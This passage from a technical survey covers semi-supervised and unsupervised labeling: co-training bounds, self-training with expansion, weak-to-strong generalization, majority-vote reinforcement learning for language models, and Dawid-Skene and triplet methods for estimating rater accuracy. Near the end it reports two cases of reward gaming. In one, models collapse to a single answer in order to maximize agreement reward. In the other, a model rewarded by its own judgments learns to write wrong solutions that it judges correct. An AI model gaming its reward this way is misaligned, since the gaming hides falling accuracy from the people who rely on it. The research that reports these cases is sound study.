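The assumption also rules out any other property that shows up in both views. Suppose some of the pages are in English and some in Spanish, and links are always in the language of the page they point to. Then a page's text helps predict its links even when we know whether the page belongs to a course, so the views aren't independent. The graph has four components, one for each combination of language and label, so 16 labelings are compatible with it. One of them separates English from Spanish perfectly and is useless for finding courses. The same problem can arise when we treat the two halves of a contrast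 pair as views, because a language model's activations may reflect many properties of a question besides its answer.

### What disagreement reveals

Blum and Mitchell's theorem shows that learning is possible but doesn't give a way to measure how well a particular pair of classifiers performs. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001) provide one in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*. They keep the independence assumption, under which the label is the only connection between the views. Two classifiers that use different views can then agree more often than chance only if both track the label.

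Take all the examples to which the second rule gives a certain label, and let d be the share of these to which the first rule gives a different one. With unlimited unlabeled data, the first rule's error rate on examples that truly belong to that class is at most

d / (1 − 2d)

The limit on the error rate is 5.6% when the rules disagree on 5% of examples, 12.5% when they disagree on 10%, and 50% when they disagree on 25%. This limit can be far above the true error rate. For example, if two classes are equally common and two independent rules are each right 90% of the time, the rules disagree on 18% of examples. The limit is then 28%, although the true error rate is 10%.

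To account for the limited number of examples, Dasgupta and colleagues add a sampling term to the numerator and subtract twice that term from the denominator. The term is larger for rules that take longer to write down but shrinks as the number of unlabeled examples grows, so complicated rules are acceptable if there are enough unlabeled examples. The guarantee covers all pairs of rules at once, so it still holds for the pair a program finds by searching for the least disagreement.

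Agreement still can't distinguish a rule from the same rule with its labels swapped, so a few labeled examples are needed to determine which label is which. The bound doesn't cover constant rules because it requires a low disagreement rate for each label separately. A rule that always answers "positive" never predicts "negative", so disagreement can't be measured for that label.

The bound also allows rules to abstain, and it counts errors only on the examples that a rule answers. This supports the common practice of adding labels only where a classifier is confident. A rule that answers rarely but accurately may look no better than chance if it has to guess on the rest.

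All of this depends on independence, however. If a page and its links are always in the same language, a search for rules that agree may find rules that separate English from Spanish. The disagreement rate would then be zero, and the formula would wrongly give an error rate of zero.

### Weaker conditions

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, replaced independence with a weaker condition. Consider only the positive examples, and let S₁ be any set of first views and S₂ any set of second views. Weak dependence requires that

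Pr(S₂ | S₁) ≥ α·Pr(S₂)

for some fixed α above zero. Independence means that the two probabilities are equal. If α is 0.1, knowing that the first view is in S₁ can make S₂ up to ten times less likely, but can never rule it out.

*Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) shows that weak dependence is still a strong requirement. Suppose a program can recognize just 0.1% of the positive pages from their text, and trains a classifier on the links to those pages until it misses at most 1% of them. Under weak dependence with α = 0.1, the classifier's miss rate on all positive pages is at most ten times higher, or 10%. A single round therefore raises coverage from 0.1% to at least 90%. Real co-training programs go through many rounds, which would be unnecessary if either condition held and the learners were this good.

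Balcan and colleagues propose a condition called expansion, which explains why repeated rounds help. Let S₁ and S₂ now be the sets of first and second views that the program confidently recognizes as positive. The positive examples are ε-expanding if, for every choice of S₁ and S₂,

Pr(exactly one view recognized) ≥ ε × min[Pr(both recognized), Pr(neither recognized)]

For example, if ε is 0.5 and the program recognizes both views of 10% of the positives and neither view of most others, it must recognize exactly one view of at least another 5% of them. One classifier can learn something new from the other on those examples.

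Co-training stops when there are no pages that only one of the two classifiers can label confidently. This is why Balcan and colleagues call expansion necessary "in some sense". It isn't strictly necessary, because the definition requires every possible pair of sets to expand, and a few pairs that don't would do no harm if the program never reached them.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and both classifiers recognize the same 1% of the positives. Then exactly one classifier recognizes at least another 0.5%. The program trains both classifiers on the combined 1.5%. If each misses at most a sixteenth of these, both will recognize at least 1.3% of the positives after one round. The share that both recognize more than doubles every three rounds, as long as the positives that neither classifier recognizes outnumber those that both do. Later the growth slows, and the share of positives that at least one classifier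 misses falls by half or more every 16 rounds.

The proof assumes that a classifier is never wrong when it is confident. This is possible for some kinds of rule. If the positives fill a rectangle, for example, the smallest rectangle around the known positives never includes a negative. With this assumption, only the positive class has to expand. This suits a search for documents on one topic, since documents on other topics may have little in common with each other.

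Expansion can hold even when the two views are nearly the same. Suppose each view is a point with d coordinates, and the second copies the first but gives one randomly chosen coordinate a new random value. This violates weak dependence, because two points that differ in every coordinate never occur together. But the positives still expand, with ε on the order of 1/d, so co-training can succeed if it runs for enough rounds, although it would learn nothing if the views were exact copies.

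In another example, each view has clusters, and each cluster in the first view is linked to only three in the second. If the links are random, a label for one page spreads to its whole cluster, then to three clusters in the other view, and from there to several more in the first. If the clusters instead formed two groups with no links between them, labels could not spread from one group to the other. Theorists use a similar idea to study neural networks that learn from a single view, where altered copies of an example provide the links.

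### When the links are noisy

Balcan and colleagues also simulated what happens when some links are wrong. They created 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view and gave each cluster in the first view three random links to the second. A fraction η of the links led to a cluster of the opposite class. Starting from a few positive clusters, the program labeled everything it could reach as positive, round by round.

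With η = 0.001, only about 30 of the 30,000 links were wrong. But the label "positive" eventually spread among the negative clusters too, because they were connected to each other as closely as the positive ones were. Accuracy rose while most of the newly labeled clusters were positive, then fell. With a higher η, the mistakes began to spread sooner.

According to their analysis, if the classes are equally large, accuracy peaks when the program has labeled exactly half of all examples positive. Someone who knows that the classes are equal in size could stop there. Otherwise, finding the right stopping point requires labeled examples. A program that continues until nothing changes may label everything positive.

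### Splitting one view into two

Most data don't come with two natural views, but a program can create them, for instance by dividing the vocabulary in half and treating a document's words from each half as one view. Nigam and Ghani (2000) found in *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* that when the features had a natural and independent split, algorithms that used it did better than algorithms that ignored it. When there was no natural split, co-training with an artificial one could still outperform methods that used no split.

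Splitting one set of features into two artificial views is most promising when the features contain many redundant clues. A long article about baseball contains dozens of telltale words, and either half of the vocabulary will probably include enough of them to identify the topic. But the two halves are unlikely to be independent, even within a class. If "home" goes into one half and "run" into the other, the two words will still tend to occur together among articles about baseball. Checking whether each half is sufficient, and how closely the two are related within each class, requires labeled examples, and people use co-training because they have few of them.

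Separate views aren't always necessary. Abney pointed out in 2004 that Yarowsky's algorithm, unlike co-training, doesn't require two views that are independent given the label. It therefore applies to more kinds of data, but its success is harder to explain. In 2002 Abney had proposed a condition, precision independence, under which the algorithm could be shown to work, but Abney judged that condition unsatisfactory in 2004.

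## When does training on a model's own guesses correct its mistakes?

Yarowsky's program is an early example of self-training, in which a classifier learns from guessed labels, called pseudo-labels. In the simplest version, an engineer trains a classifier on a few labeled examples, uses it to guess labels for many unlabeled ones, and trains a second classifier on the guesses. The guesses add no new information about the correct labels, so it isn't obvious why the second classifier should be better than the first. If the second classifier is flexible enough, it can reproduce the pseudo-labels, including the mistakes.

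Entropy minimization is closely related. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. If p is the predicted probability of "positive", the entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy of a binary prediction is highest when the predicted probability of "positive" is 0.5, and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Training a classifier to lower its entropy on unlabeled examples therefore pushes a prediction of 0.6 toward 1 and a prediction of 0.4 toward 0. Training on pseudo-labels, "positive" for the first example and "negative" for the second, does the same. Neither method uses the correct answer.

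Input consistency requires the classifier to give the same answer for an example and for altered copies of it, such as a cropped photograph or a reworded sentence. This brings in outside knowledge, because the engineer has to choose alterations that don't change the correct label.

### How self-training can repair or ruin a classifier

Li, Chang and colleagues study a simple form of self-training in *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025). They ask whether a language model could carry it out within a single prompt, and find that a simplified one-layer network gains nothing from unlabeled examples, while deeper networks can imitate repeated pseudo-labeling. Let each row of a table X hold the features of one example, and let μ be the weights of a linear classifier. One round of self-training consists of two steps:

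- pseudo-labels: ŷ = Xμ
- new weights: μ′ = Xᵀŷ

The sign of each pseudo-label gives the class and its size gives the confidence. Together, the steps multiply the weights by XᵀX. If the features are uncorrelated, this multiplies each weight by the average square of its feature, up to a common scale factor.

Suppose movie reviews have two unrelated features. Tone is +1 or −1 and determines the correct label, while length is +2 or −2. Training on a few labeled reviews gives tone a weight of 1 and, by coincidence, gives length a weight of 0.25. The score is then ±1 ± 0.5, so its sign always follows tone and every review gets the correct label. One round of self-training multiplies the weight on length by 4, so both weights become 1. The score is now ±1 ± 2, so its sign follows length and the classifier is right half the time.

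Now suppose tone is ±2 and length is ±1, and the classifier starts with weights of 0.25 on tone and 1 on length. Its guesses follow length at first, but one round of self-training makes it classify every example correctly. In both cases self-training amplifies the more prominent feature, whether or not that feature is the one the user wants.

### Neighborhoods, expansion and separation

In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) work out when input consistency makes self-training correct mistakes. They start with a set of permitted alterations. For each example x, let B(x) contain every point within a small distance r of some altered copy of x. Two examples are neighbors if their sets overlap. The neighborhood N(V) of a group of examples V contains the members of V and all their neighbors.

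Expansion requires small groups to have larger neighborhoods. Let Pᵢ(V) be the share of class i that falls in V. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every group V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a has

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c·Pᵢ(V), 1}

With a = 0.5 and c = 1.5, for example, the neighborhood of any group containing 20% of the cat photographs must contain at least 30% of them. This condition corresponds to the expansion condition for co-training, with an example and its neighbor as the two views.

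Separation requires that neighbors rarely belong to different classes. Precisely, at most a share μ of all examples may have a point in B(x) whose correct label differs from that of x. (This μ has nothing to do with the weights above.)

### Finding the classes without labels

For a classifier G, let R(G) be the share of examples x for which G labels some point in B(x) differently from x. A classifier that gives everything the same label has R(G) = 0, so Wei and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest R(G) among those that give each label to a share of examples greater than max{2/(c − 1), 2}·R(G).

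Their theorem assumes (½, c)-expansion with c above 1, and that the smallest true class has a share above max{2/(c − 1), 2}·μ. With the best matching of labels to classes, the chosen classifier's error rate is then at most

max{c/(c − 1), 2}·μ

If c = 1.5 and μ = 0.5%, the error rate is at most 1.5%, provided every true class contains more than 2% of the examples. The matching is necessary because, as with the six points, unlabeled data can't determine the names of the classes.

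The reasoning is simplest for a perfectly consistent classifier. Suppose it gave some cats one label and the rest another. The smaller group contains at most half of the cats, so by expansion its neighborhood is larger than the group itself and must include a cat from the other group. That cat shares an altered copy with a cat in the smaller group. Consistency requires both cats to have the copy's label, which contradicts the assumption that their labels differ. Each true class therefore has only one label. The classifier must use every label, and there are as many labels as classes, so no two classes can share a label.

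Training on a model's own guesses can correct its mistakes even when classes don't form tight clusters. Wei and colleagues give an example with bell-shaped classes in d dimensions, where two examples of the same class are typically about 1.4 apart. It is enough for the centers of the classes to be about √(ln d / d) apart, up to a constant factor, which is about 0.03 in 10,000 dimensions. Grouping nearby training examples would fail, because examples from the same class are almost as far apart as examples from different classes.

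Training examples are usually too far apart to be neighbors, so expansion has to hold across all possible examples. Wei and colleagues looked for evidence of this in pictures from an image generator. They searched everything the generator could produce and found correctly classified neighbors of misclassified pictures. The closest matches among 100,000 sampled pictures were much further away. A network trained on samples can benefit from the links between neighboring pictures only if its consistency carries over to pictures it hasn't seen.

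### How correct neighbors outvote a mistake

Pseudo-labels can show which name belongs to which class, but some of them are wrong. Suppose 1,000 photographs represent all possible photographs of cats. A first classifier labels 100 of them "dog" and labels every dog correctly. Assume that no cat is a neighbor of a dog and that c is 6, so any group among the 100 has a neighborhood at least six times its size. A second classifier must give neighbors the same label while agreeing with the pseudo-labels as often as possible.

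The correct labeling disagrees with 100 pseudo-labels. If the second classifier copied all 100 mistakes, it would also have to label the neighbors of those cats "dog". Those neighbors include at least 600 cats, and at least 500 of them have the correct pseudo-label "cat", so copying the mistakes would cause at least 500 disagreements with the pseudo-labels.

The second classifier might copy only some of the mistakes. Suppose it labels v of the 100 cats "dog". Their neighborhood contains at least 6v cats, and the first classifier mislabeled at most 100 of these, so the second classifier contradicts at least 6v − 100 correct pseudo-labels. It also contradicts the 100 − v wrong pseudo-labels that it didn't copy. Its total can't exceed 100, the number of pseudo-labels that the correct labeling contradicts, so it contradicts at most v correct ones. Therefore 6v − 100 is at most v, which means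 v is at most 20. That leaves at most 20 old mistakes and 20 new ones, compared with 100 at the start.

The general theorem allows some inconsistency. Let D(G) be the share of examples on which G disagrees with the pseudo-labels, and e the error rate of the pseudo-labels. The second classifier minimizes

(c + 1)/(c − 1)·D(G) + 2c/(c − 1)·R(G)

and its error rate is then at most

2/(c − 1)·e + 2c/(c − 1)·μ

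With c = 6, this is 0.4e + 2.4μ. At c = 3 the first term equals e, which is why the theorem requires c to be above 3. It also requires the first classifier to be wrong on less than a third of each class. Expansion only has to hold for groups up to the largest share of any class that the first classifier gets wrong, but c can't exceed 1 divided by that share. In the bell-curve example, tripling the radius of the neighborhoods gives c = 6 for groups of up to 16% of a class.

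### When classes fall apart or touch

Expansion fails if a class has disconnected pieces. Self-training then gives each isolated piece whichever label most of its pseudo-labels have. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cats are hairless and have no neighbors among the other cats. If the first classifier labels 30 of them "dog", the second, which must give all 50 the same label, labels them "dog" because that contradicts only 20 pseudo-labels instead of 30. The number of mistakes rises from 30 to 50. If the first classifier had been wrong on only 20 of them, self-training would have corrected all 20.

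Without pseudo-labels, even the grouping is uncertain. If cats form two isolated pieces and dogs form one, three ways of dividing the pieces between two labels are perfectly consistent, and only one separates cats from dogs. The same problem can arise with the politicians' statements if the alterations are paraphrases. A paraphrase usually preserves both the truth of a statement and its political slant, so true statements from the left may have no links to true statements from the right.

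Separation fails if alterations are strong enough to remove the difference between classes. If a tight crop sometimes shows only the lawn, the same crop could come from a photograph of a cat or one of a dog. A classifier that gives both photographs the same label as that crop must get one of them wrong. If e is 10%, c is 6 and μ is 3%, the limit on the error rate is 4% + 7.2% = 11.2%, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. Stronger alterations help by linking more examples within a class, but they also raise μ once they begin to link different classes.

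A few links between classes do less damage here than in the co-training simulation of Balcan and colleagues, which spread labels along every link. The classifier of Wei and colleagues can be inconsistent on the few examples at the border, which its training objective penalizes less than contradicting the pseudo-labels of a whole class.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Pseudo-labels can also come from a different model. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger student model learns from a weaker teacher's labels and becomes more accurate than the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues found this effect widely in language models in 2023. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan explain it with expansion in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). A student that gives neighbors the same label can't copy the teacher's mistakes without also mislabeling neighbors that the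 teacher labeled correctly.

Their theory relaxes two of the earlier requirements. The student may label some neighbors of any example differently, as long as it gives most examples the same label as most of their neighbors. Also, the only groups that have to expand are those the student could produce by being right or wrong, since the theorem doesn't depend on the others.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a crude teacher that labels a movie review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can match this teacher perfectly by counting the same two words, and it then learns nothing else. The researchers instead trained a linear classifier on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes to represent a text's meaning. They used paraphrases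 as neighbors.

In their version of expansion, c compares two shares. If the student is right on 80% of the reviews that the teacher labeled correctly, the neighborhood of those reviews must include at least c × 80% of the reviews that the teacher got wrong. Let α be the teacher's error rate on a class and D the share of its labels that the student contradicts. Leaving aside reviews on which the student is inconsistent, its error rate is at most

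D + α(1 − 1.5c)

This is below α if D is less than 1.5cα. The results for reviews with at least one of the two words were as follows.

| True class | Teacher's error | c | Student contradicts teacher | Predicted limit on student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student's figures are the worst of five training runs, and the predicted limits come from a tighter version of the formula. For negative reviews, the student contradicted 12% of the labels, which is below the 1.5cα value of 14%, and it corrected most of the teacher's mistakes. For positive reviews, the student contradicted 29% of the labels, which is above the 1.5cα value of 25%, and it did slightly worse than the teacher. On reviews that the teacher didn't label, the student was wrong on at most 16% of the negative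 ones and 29% of the positive ones.

The theory predicts that a student will copy the teacher's mistakes that it can fit without making new ones. Suppose the teacher mislabels every sarcastic review, and the student's representation clearly separates sarcastic reviews from the rest. The student can then learn to mislabel sarcastic reviews and still label everything else correctly. A more capable student may be more consistent across paraphrases, but it may also represent the teacher's mistakes well enough to copy them exactly, so it is not always better.

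Lang and colleagues found c by trial and error, because searching for the worst-expanding group is too slow, and they report results for only one small task. Measuring c also requires knowing which of the teacher's labels are wrong, so someone without correct labels can't use it to check whether a student has become more accurate than its teacher.

### Language models that vote on their own answers

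A language model can give different answers each time it attempts a question, and its most common answer is often more accurate than a single attempt. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) uses this for self-training. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Responses that reach this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the process repeats with new responses.

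Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems, after training on the same problems without their answers. It rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on an easier set, MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

Training on a model's own guesses can't correct a wrong majority answer to a question considered alone. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the reward drives the probability of the model's most common answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 35%, and each round doubles the odds of the majority answer. After three rounds, the wrong answer is at 84% and the right one at 9%.

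Sampling more responses doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes more often than not. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors from chance in sampling from errors in the model's underlying preference. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each response is independently right with probability ρ. The chance that the majority of m responses differs from the answer the model prefers is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). With 201 responses, the majority is wrong at most 1.8% of the time if ρ = 0.6, but at least 98.2% of the time if ρ = 0.4. The responses agree with each other equally often in both cases, so agreement doesn't show whether the majority is right.

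But the same weights answer every question, so better reasoning on one problem may carry over to another. Zuo and colleagues found evidence of this in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. After training, the accuracy of its single responses to AMC competition problems averaged more than 20 points above that of its majority answers before training. If training had only locked in the original majority answers, accuracy couldn't have risen above the accuracy of those answers.

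Zuo and colleagues also attribute the gains to most rewards being correct even when the pseudo-label is wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions at first, but 92% of rewards were correct, because wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the wrong majority and correctly received a reward of 0. However, training can reinforce only wrong answers even when most rewards are correct. If 11 of 64 responses agree on a wrong answer, 5 are right and the other 48 are scattered among other wrong answers, 75% of the rewards are correct, yet every response with a positive reward is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the share of wrong majorities also rises sharply with the difficulty of the questions, so they are more common on the questions where the model most needs to improve.

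### Settling on one answer

A model rewarded for agreement can also earn that reward by giving the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers to about 17,000 difficult mathematics problems. Its accuracy on three other sets of problems roughly doubled, then began to fall after 400 to 600 training steps, just as its reward suddenly increased. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The method of Wei and colleagues would prevent this by requiring every label to be common enough, but open-ended mathematics problems have no fixed list of labels to which that rule could apply.

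When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME problems alone, accuracy didn't collapse. They suggest that the model soon gave the same answer to each problem every time, so it could gain no more reward by changing, whereas a large collection keeps providing new problems on which agreement can still increase.

How often training fails depends on the model and the reward. Wang and colleagues report that, across 30 combinations of five models and six tests, training on majority answers collapsed three times and RENT, which rewards a model for being certain and so resembles entropy minimization, collapsed 11 times. These counts leave out some severe losses, such as one model's fall from 39.5% to 10.9% when it trained on majority answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions.

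Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, are more pessimistic. They trained models on 1,024 problems and tested them on others. Training on majority answers improved only models specialized in mathematics, and rewarding self-certainty caused collapse in every setting. Zuo and colleagues had found gains in a wider range of models, but mostly on the questions used for training, which is an easier test. Llama-3.2-3B, a general model, did benefit from majority answers when Rahman and colleagues first trained it on worked-out mathematical reasoning. Additional training on mathematical text beforehand increased the gains. Both kinds of training give a model more correct knowledge before it learns from its own answers.

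Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of labeled problems, 1% of the collection.
- They computed the majority answers once, from the original model. A constant answer then earns little, because the pseudo-labels no longer change along with the model. Final accuracy was about the same as with updated pseudo-labels.
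- They trained only on the third of the problems where the original model agreed with itself most, which takes no labels.

The second and third remedies avoid collapse but still teach the model its mistakes wherever it was consistently wrong. Correcting those takes information from outside the model, though possibly not much. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward came from its judgments of its own solutions, and it eventually learned to write wrong solutions that it judged correct. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell sharply. Supplying the true answers for 1% of the prompts was enough to prevent this.

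## How can the accuracy of noisy labeling rules be worked out without labels?

A language model that gives the same answer 64 times may be repeating one mistake. Agreement between separate sources is better evidence, provided their mistakes are unrelated. When several doctors assess the same patients, or several hand-written rules sort the same emails, their votes alone are enough, under certain conditions, to work out how often each source is right.

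### Raters and a hidden answer

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate the error rates of medical observers when nobody knows the patients' true conditions. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyzes the 1979 data, in which five anesthetists rated the health of 45 surgical patients on a four-point scale.

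The model gives each patient a hidden true category, k, which occurs with probability πₖ. Each rater j has an error matrix, whose entry θ(j, k, y) is the chance that the rater answers y when the truth is k. The raters' errors are independent once we know the true category, so the probability of seeing a patient's ratings y₁, y₂, y₃ is

Σₖ πₖ · θ(1, k, y₁) · θ(2, k, y₂) · θ(3, k, y₃)

If we knew the true categories, we could find the error matrices by counting. If we knew the error matrices, we could calculate how likely each category is for each patient. We know neither, so the expectation-maximization algorithm (EM) alternates between the two calculations:

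1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Count how often each rater matches the guesses, and treat the result as the rater's accuracy.
3. Use these accuracies to recalculate the probability of each answer for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. An item that is probably "yes" with probability 0.7 counts as 70% of a "yes" and 30% of a "no".

Suppose raters A, B and C judge 1,000 yes/no items, half of them "yes", and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on both kinds. On average, all three will agree on 510 items, A will disagree with both others on 110, B on 150 and C on 230. Measured against the majority vote, A looks 89% accurate, B 85% and C 77%. This overestimates B and C, whose votes help to decide the majority. With these figures, A has a 30% chance of being right when it disagrees with both others, so the next round gives A partial credit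 for those items. The estimates become 88%, 82% and 72%, and after two more rounds 88%, 81% and 71%. Dawid and Skene call EM "slow but sure", and here the estimates approach the true 90%, 80% and 70% gradually.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) point out in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* that EM is guaranteed only to reach a local maximum, a set of estimates that no small change improves, so it may miss the best one. Pullin and colleagues add that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. For example, if a rater happened to judge all three of the sickest patients correctly, EM could estimate that rater's accuracy on such patients at 100%. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by adding the equivalent of about eight imaginary ratings per category, 60% of them correct.

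The imaginary ratings also help with the label-swap ambiguity, because they favor solutions in which raters are usually right. Without such help, the result can depend on the starting point. In *Data Programming using Continuous and Quality-Guided Labeling Functions*, Chatterjee, Ramakrishnan and Sarawagi (2019) show that even with rules that never make a mistake, the estimated labels can be 100% accurate from one starting point and 0% accurate from another. The version of Dawid and Skene's method in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts every rater at a random accuracy between 50% and 100%.

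The method is still in use. In *BayesPath* (2026), the rater is part of an AI system that votes on several views of the same tissue slide. Without labels, EM recovered the rater's main errors, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle.

### Three agreements, three unknowns

For yes/no answers, a short calculation can replace the repeated guessing. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, call it the triplet method. Write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. Assume that both answers are equally common, and that each source is equally accurate on both. If Y is the true answer and A is the vote of source A, then the product AY is +1 when A is right and −1 when A is wrong. Its average is

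a = E[AY] = 2 × (accuracy of A) − 1

The correlation between a source and the truth is 1 if the source is always right and 0 if it is a coin flip. For sources A, B and C with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the correlations are a = 0.8, b = 0.6 and c = 0.4.

We can't observe AY, because we don't know Y. But we can observe AB, which is +1 when A and B agree. Since Y² is always 1, AB equals (AY)(BY). If A's mistakes are independent of B's, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

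E[AB] = E[AY] · E[BY] = ab

In the example, A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives

- ab = 0.48
- ac = 0.32
- bc = 0.24

Then a² = (ab)(ac)/(bc) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a = 0.8. Dividing gives b = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and c = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4.

The square root doesn't determine the sign, because −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Correlations of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 produce the same three products, so the votes alone aren't enough to tell good sources from equally bad ones. If only C were worse than chance, ac and bc would be negative, which would show that C tends to oppose A and B but not which side is right. Fu and colleagues assume that the sources are better than chance on average, and Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of them are. If A and B were both worse than chance and C better, the majority assumption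 would reverse all the labels.

All three sources also have to carry some information. If C is a coin flip, ac and bc are both zero and the formula divides zero by zero. If C is barely better than chance, with c = 0.05, then bc is only 0.03, about the size of the random error with 1,000 items. Estimating bc as 0.06 instead of 0.03 would lower the estimate of a from 0.8 to 0.57.

### Why two sources are not enough

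With only A and B, we have only one equation, ab = 0.48. Accuracies of 90% and 80% satisfy it, but so do 98% and 75%, or 100% and 74%. Still, neither correlation can exceed 1, so if both sources beat chance, each correlation must be at least 0.48, and each source must be right at least 74% of the time.

Two yes/no sources are still too few if each source's accuracy can differ between "yes" and "no" items. There are then five unknowns: the share of items that are truly "yes", and each source's accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items. The two sources' votes can combine in four ways, and the four frequencies add up to 1, which leaves three independent measurements. With three sources, there are seven unknowns and seven measurements.

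The problem is worse with only one source. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) plots all the explanations for a rater who says "yes" 60% of the time. Every item could be a "yes", with the rater missing 40% of them. Or half of the items could be "yes", with the rater saying "yes" to 90% of those and to 30% of the rest. No amount of data from this rater would show which explanation is correct.

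People who have only two sources therefore need outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models as raters and started EM from 400 human labels.

### When the sources agree about something else

In the triplet calculation, Y can be any hidden quantity with two values that makes the sources' errors independent, so it need not be the truth.

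Suppose again that half the politicians' statements come from the left and half from the right, and that 60% of the left's statements are true and 40% of the right's. Someone writes three rules to recognize true statements, but each rule responds to vocabulary that reveals the speaker's party. If we read "left" as "true", party matches the truth 60% of the time, a correlation of 0.2. Rule A identifies the party correctly 90% of the time, rule B 80% and rule C 70%, and their errors are unrelated.

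The pairwise products are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so the method still returns 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. These numbers measure how well the rules track party. Rule A gives the true answer when it identifies party correctly and party matches the truth, or when it gets party wrong and party doesn't match the truth. This happens 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time.

| Rule | Estimated correlation | Estimated accuracy | Real correlation with truth | Real accuracy |
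|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 90% | 0.16 | 58% |
| B | 0.6 | 80% | 0.12 | 56% |
| C | 0.4 | 70% | 0.08 | 54% |

The rules violate the assumption that they are independent given the true label. Even among true statements, they tend to agree because they all respond to party. We can't detect this without labels, because every pattern of votes occurs exactly as often as it would if the rules tracked truth with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. EM would therefore make the same mistake, as would any other method that uses only the votes.

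Testing on 100 labeled statements would expose the error, because rule A would be right about 58 times instead of 90. The same check matters when language models are the raters, since their errors tend to coincide.

### Larger groups of sources

With more than three sources, there are more pairwise agreements than unknowns. Jaffe and colleagues use all of them at once. They start from the covariance matrix, a table that records how strongly each pair of classifiers varies together. If errors are independent within each class, the entry for A and B is

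4p(1 − p) · ab

where p is the share of items that are truly "yes". Here a and b come from balanced accuracy, which is the average of a classifier's accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items. Apart from the diagonal, one number per classifier therefore explains the whole table, up to a sign. Jaffe and colleagues call their approach spectral because it finds these numbers from the table's main eigenvector.

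The accuracy estimates depend on the share p. If only 10% of patients have a disease, 4p(1 − p) is 0.36, and wrongly assuming an even split would give balanced accuracies of 74%, 68% and 62% for classifiers that are really at 90%, 80% and 70%. Jaffe and colleagues show that p can also be estimated from unlabeled data, by measuring how triples of classifiers vary together, if the errors are independent in triples as well as pairs. The error in the estimate of p shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n items, the same rate as counting the true labels would give.

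Extra rules can also reveal that the independence assumption is false. Suppose rules A and B track party, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, while two new rules, D and E, track truth equally well. Party and truth still have a correlation of 0.2. The triplet method gives A an accuracy of 90% when applied to A, B and D, but 58% when applied to A, D and E. No single hidden quantity could produce both results. Fu and colleagues take the mean or median over all triplets, which would hide the conflict.

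The conflict doesn't reveal which pair of rules tracks truth, because D's two estimates are also 90% and 58%, depending on whether its partners include E. The votes show only that the two pairs track different things. If all the extra rules tracked party too, the estimates wouldn't conflict.

### Labeling functions and Snorkel

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) uses the same reasoning to build training sets. An expert writes labeling functions, short programs that each label some examples and abstain on the rest. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a complete system. One task in the paper is to find sentences stating that a chemical causes a disease. A labeling function for this task looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It returns "yes" if the chemical comes first, "no" if the disease does, and abstains if the word is missing.

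Snorkel works in three stages:

1. Experts write the labeling functions, and the system runs them on unlabeled examples.
2. A label model estimates the accuracy of each function from their agreements and disagreements, and gives each example a probability of being "yes".
3. A final classifier, such as a neural network, trains on these probabilities. An example with a probability of 0.9 counts as 90% "yes" and 10% "no".

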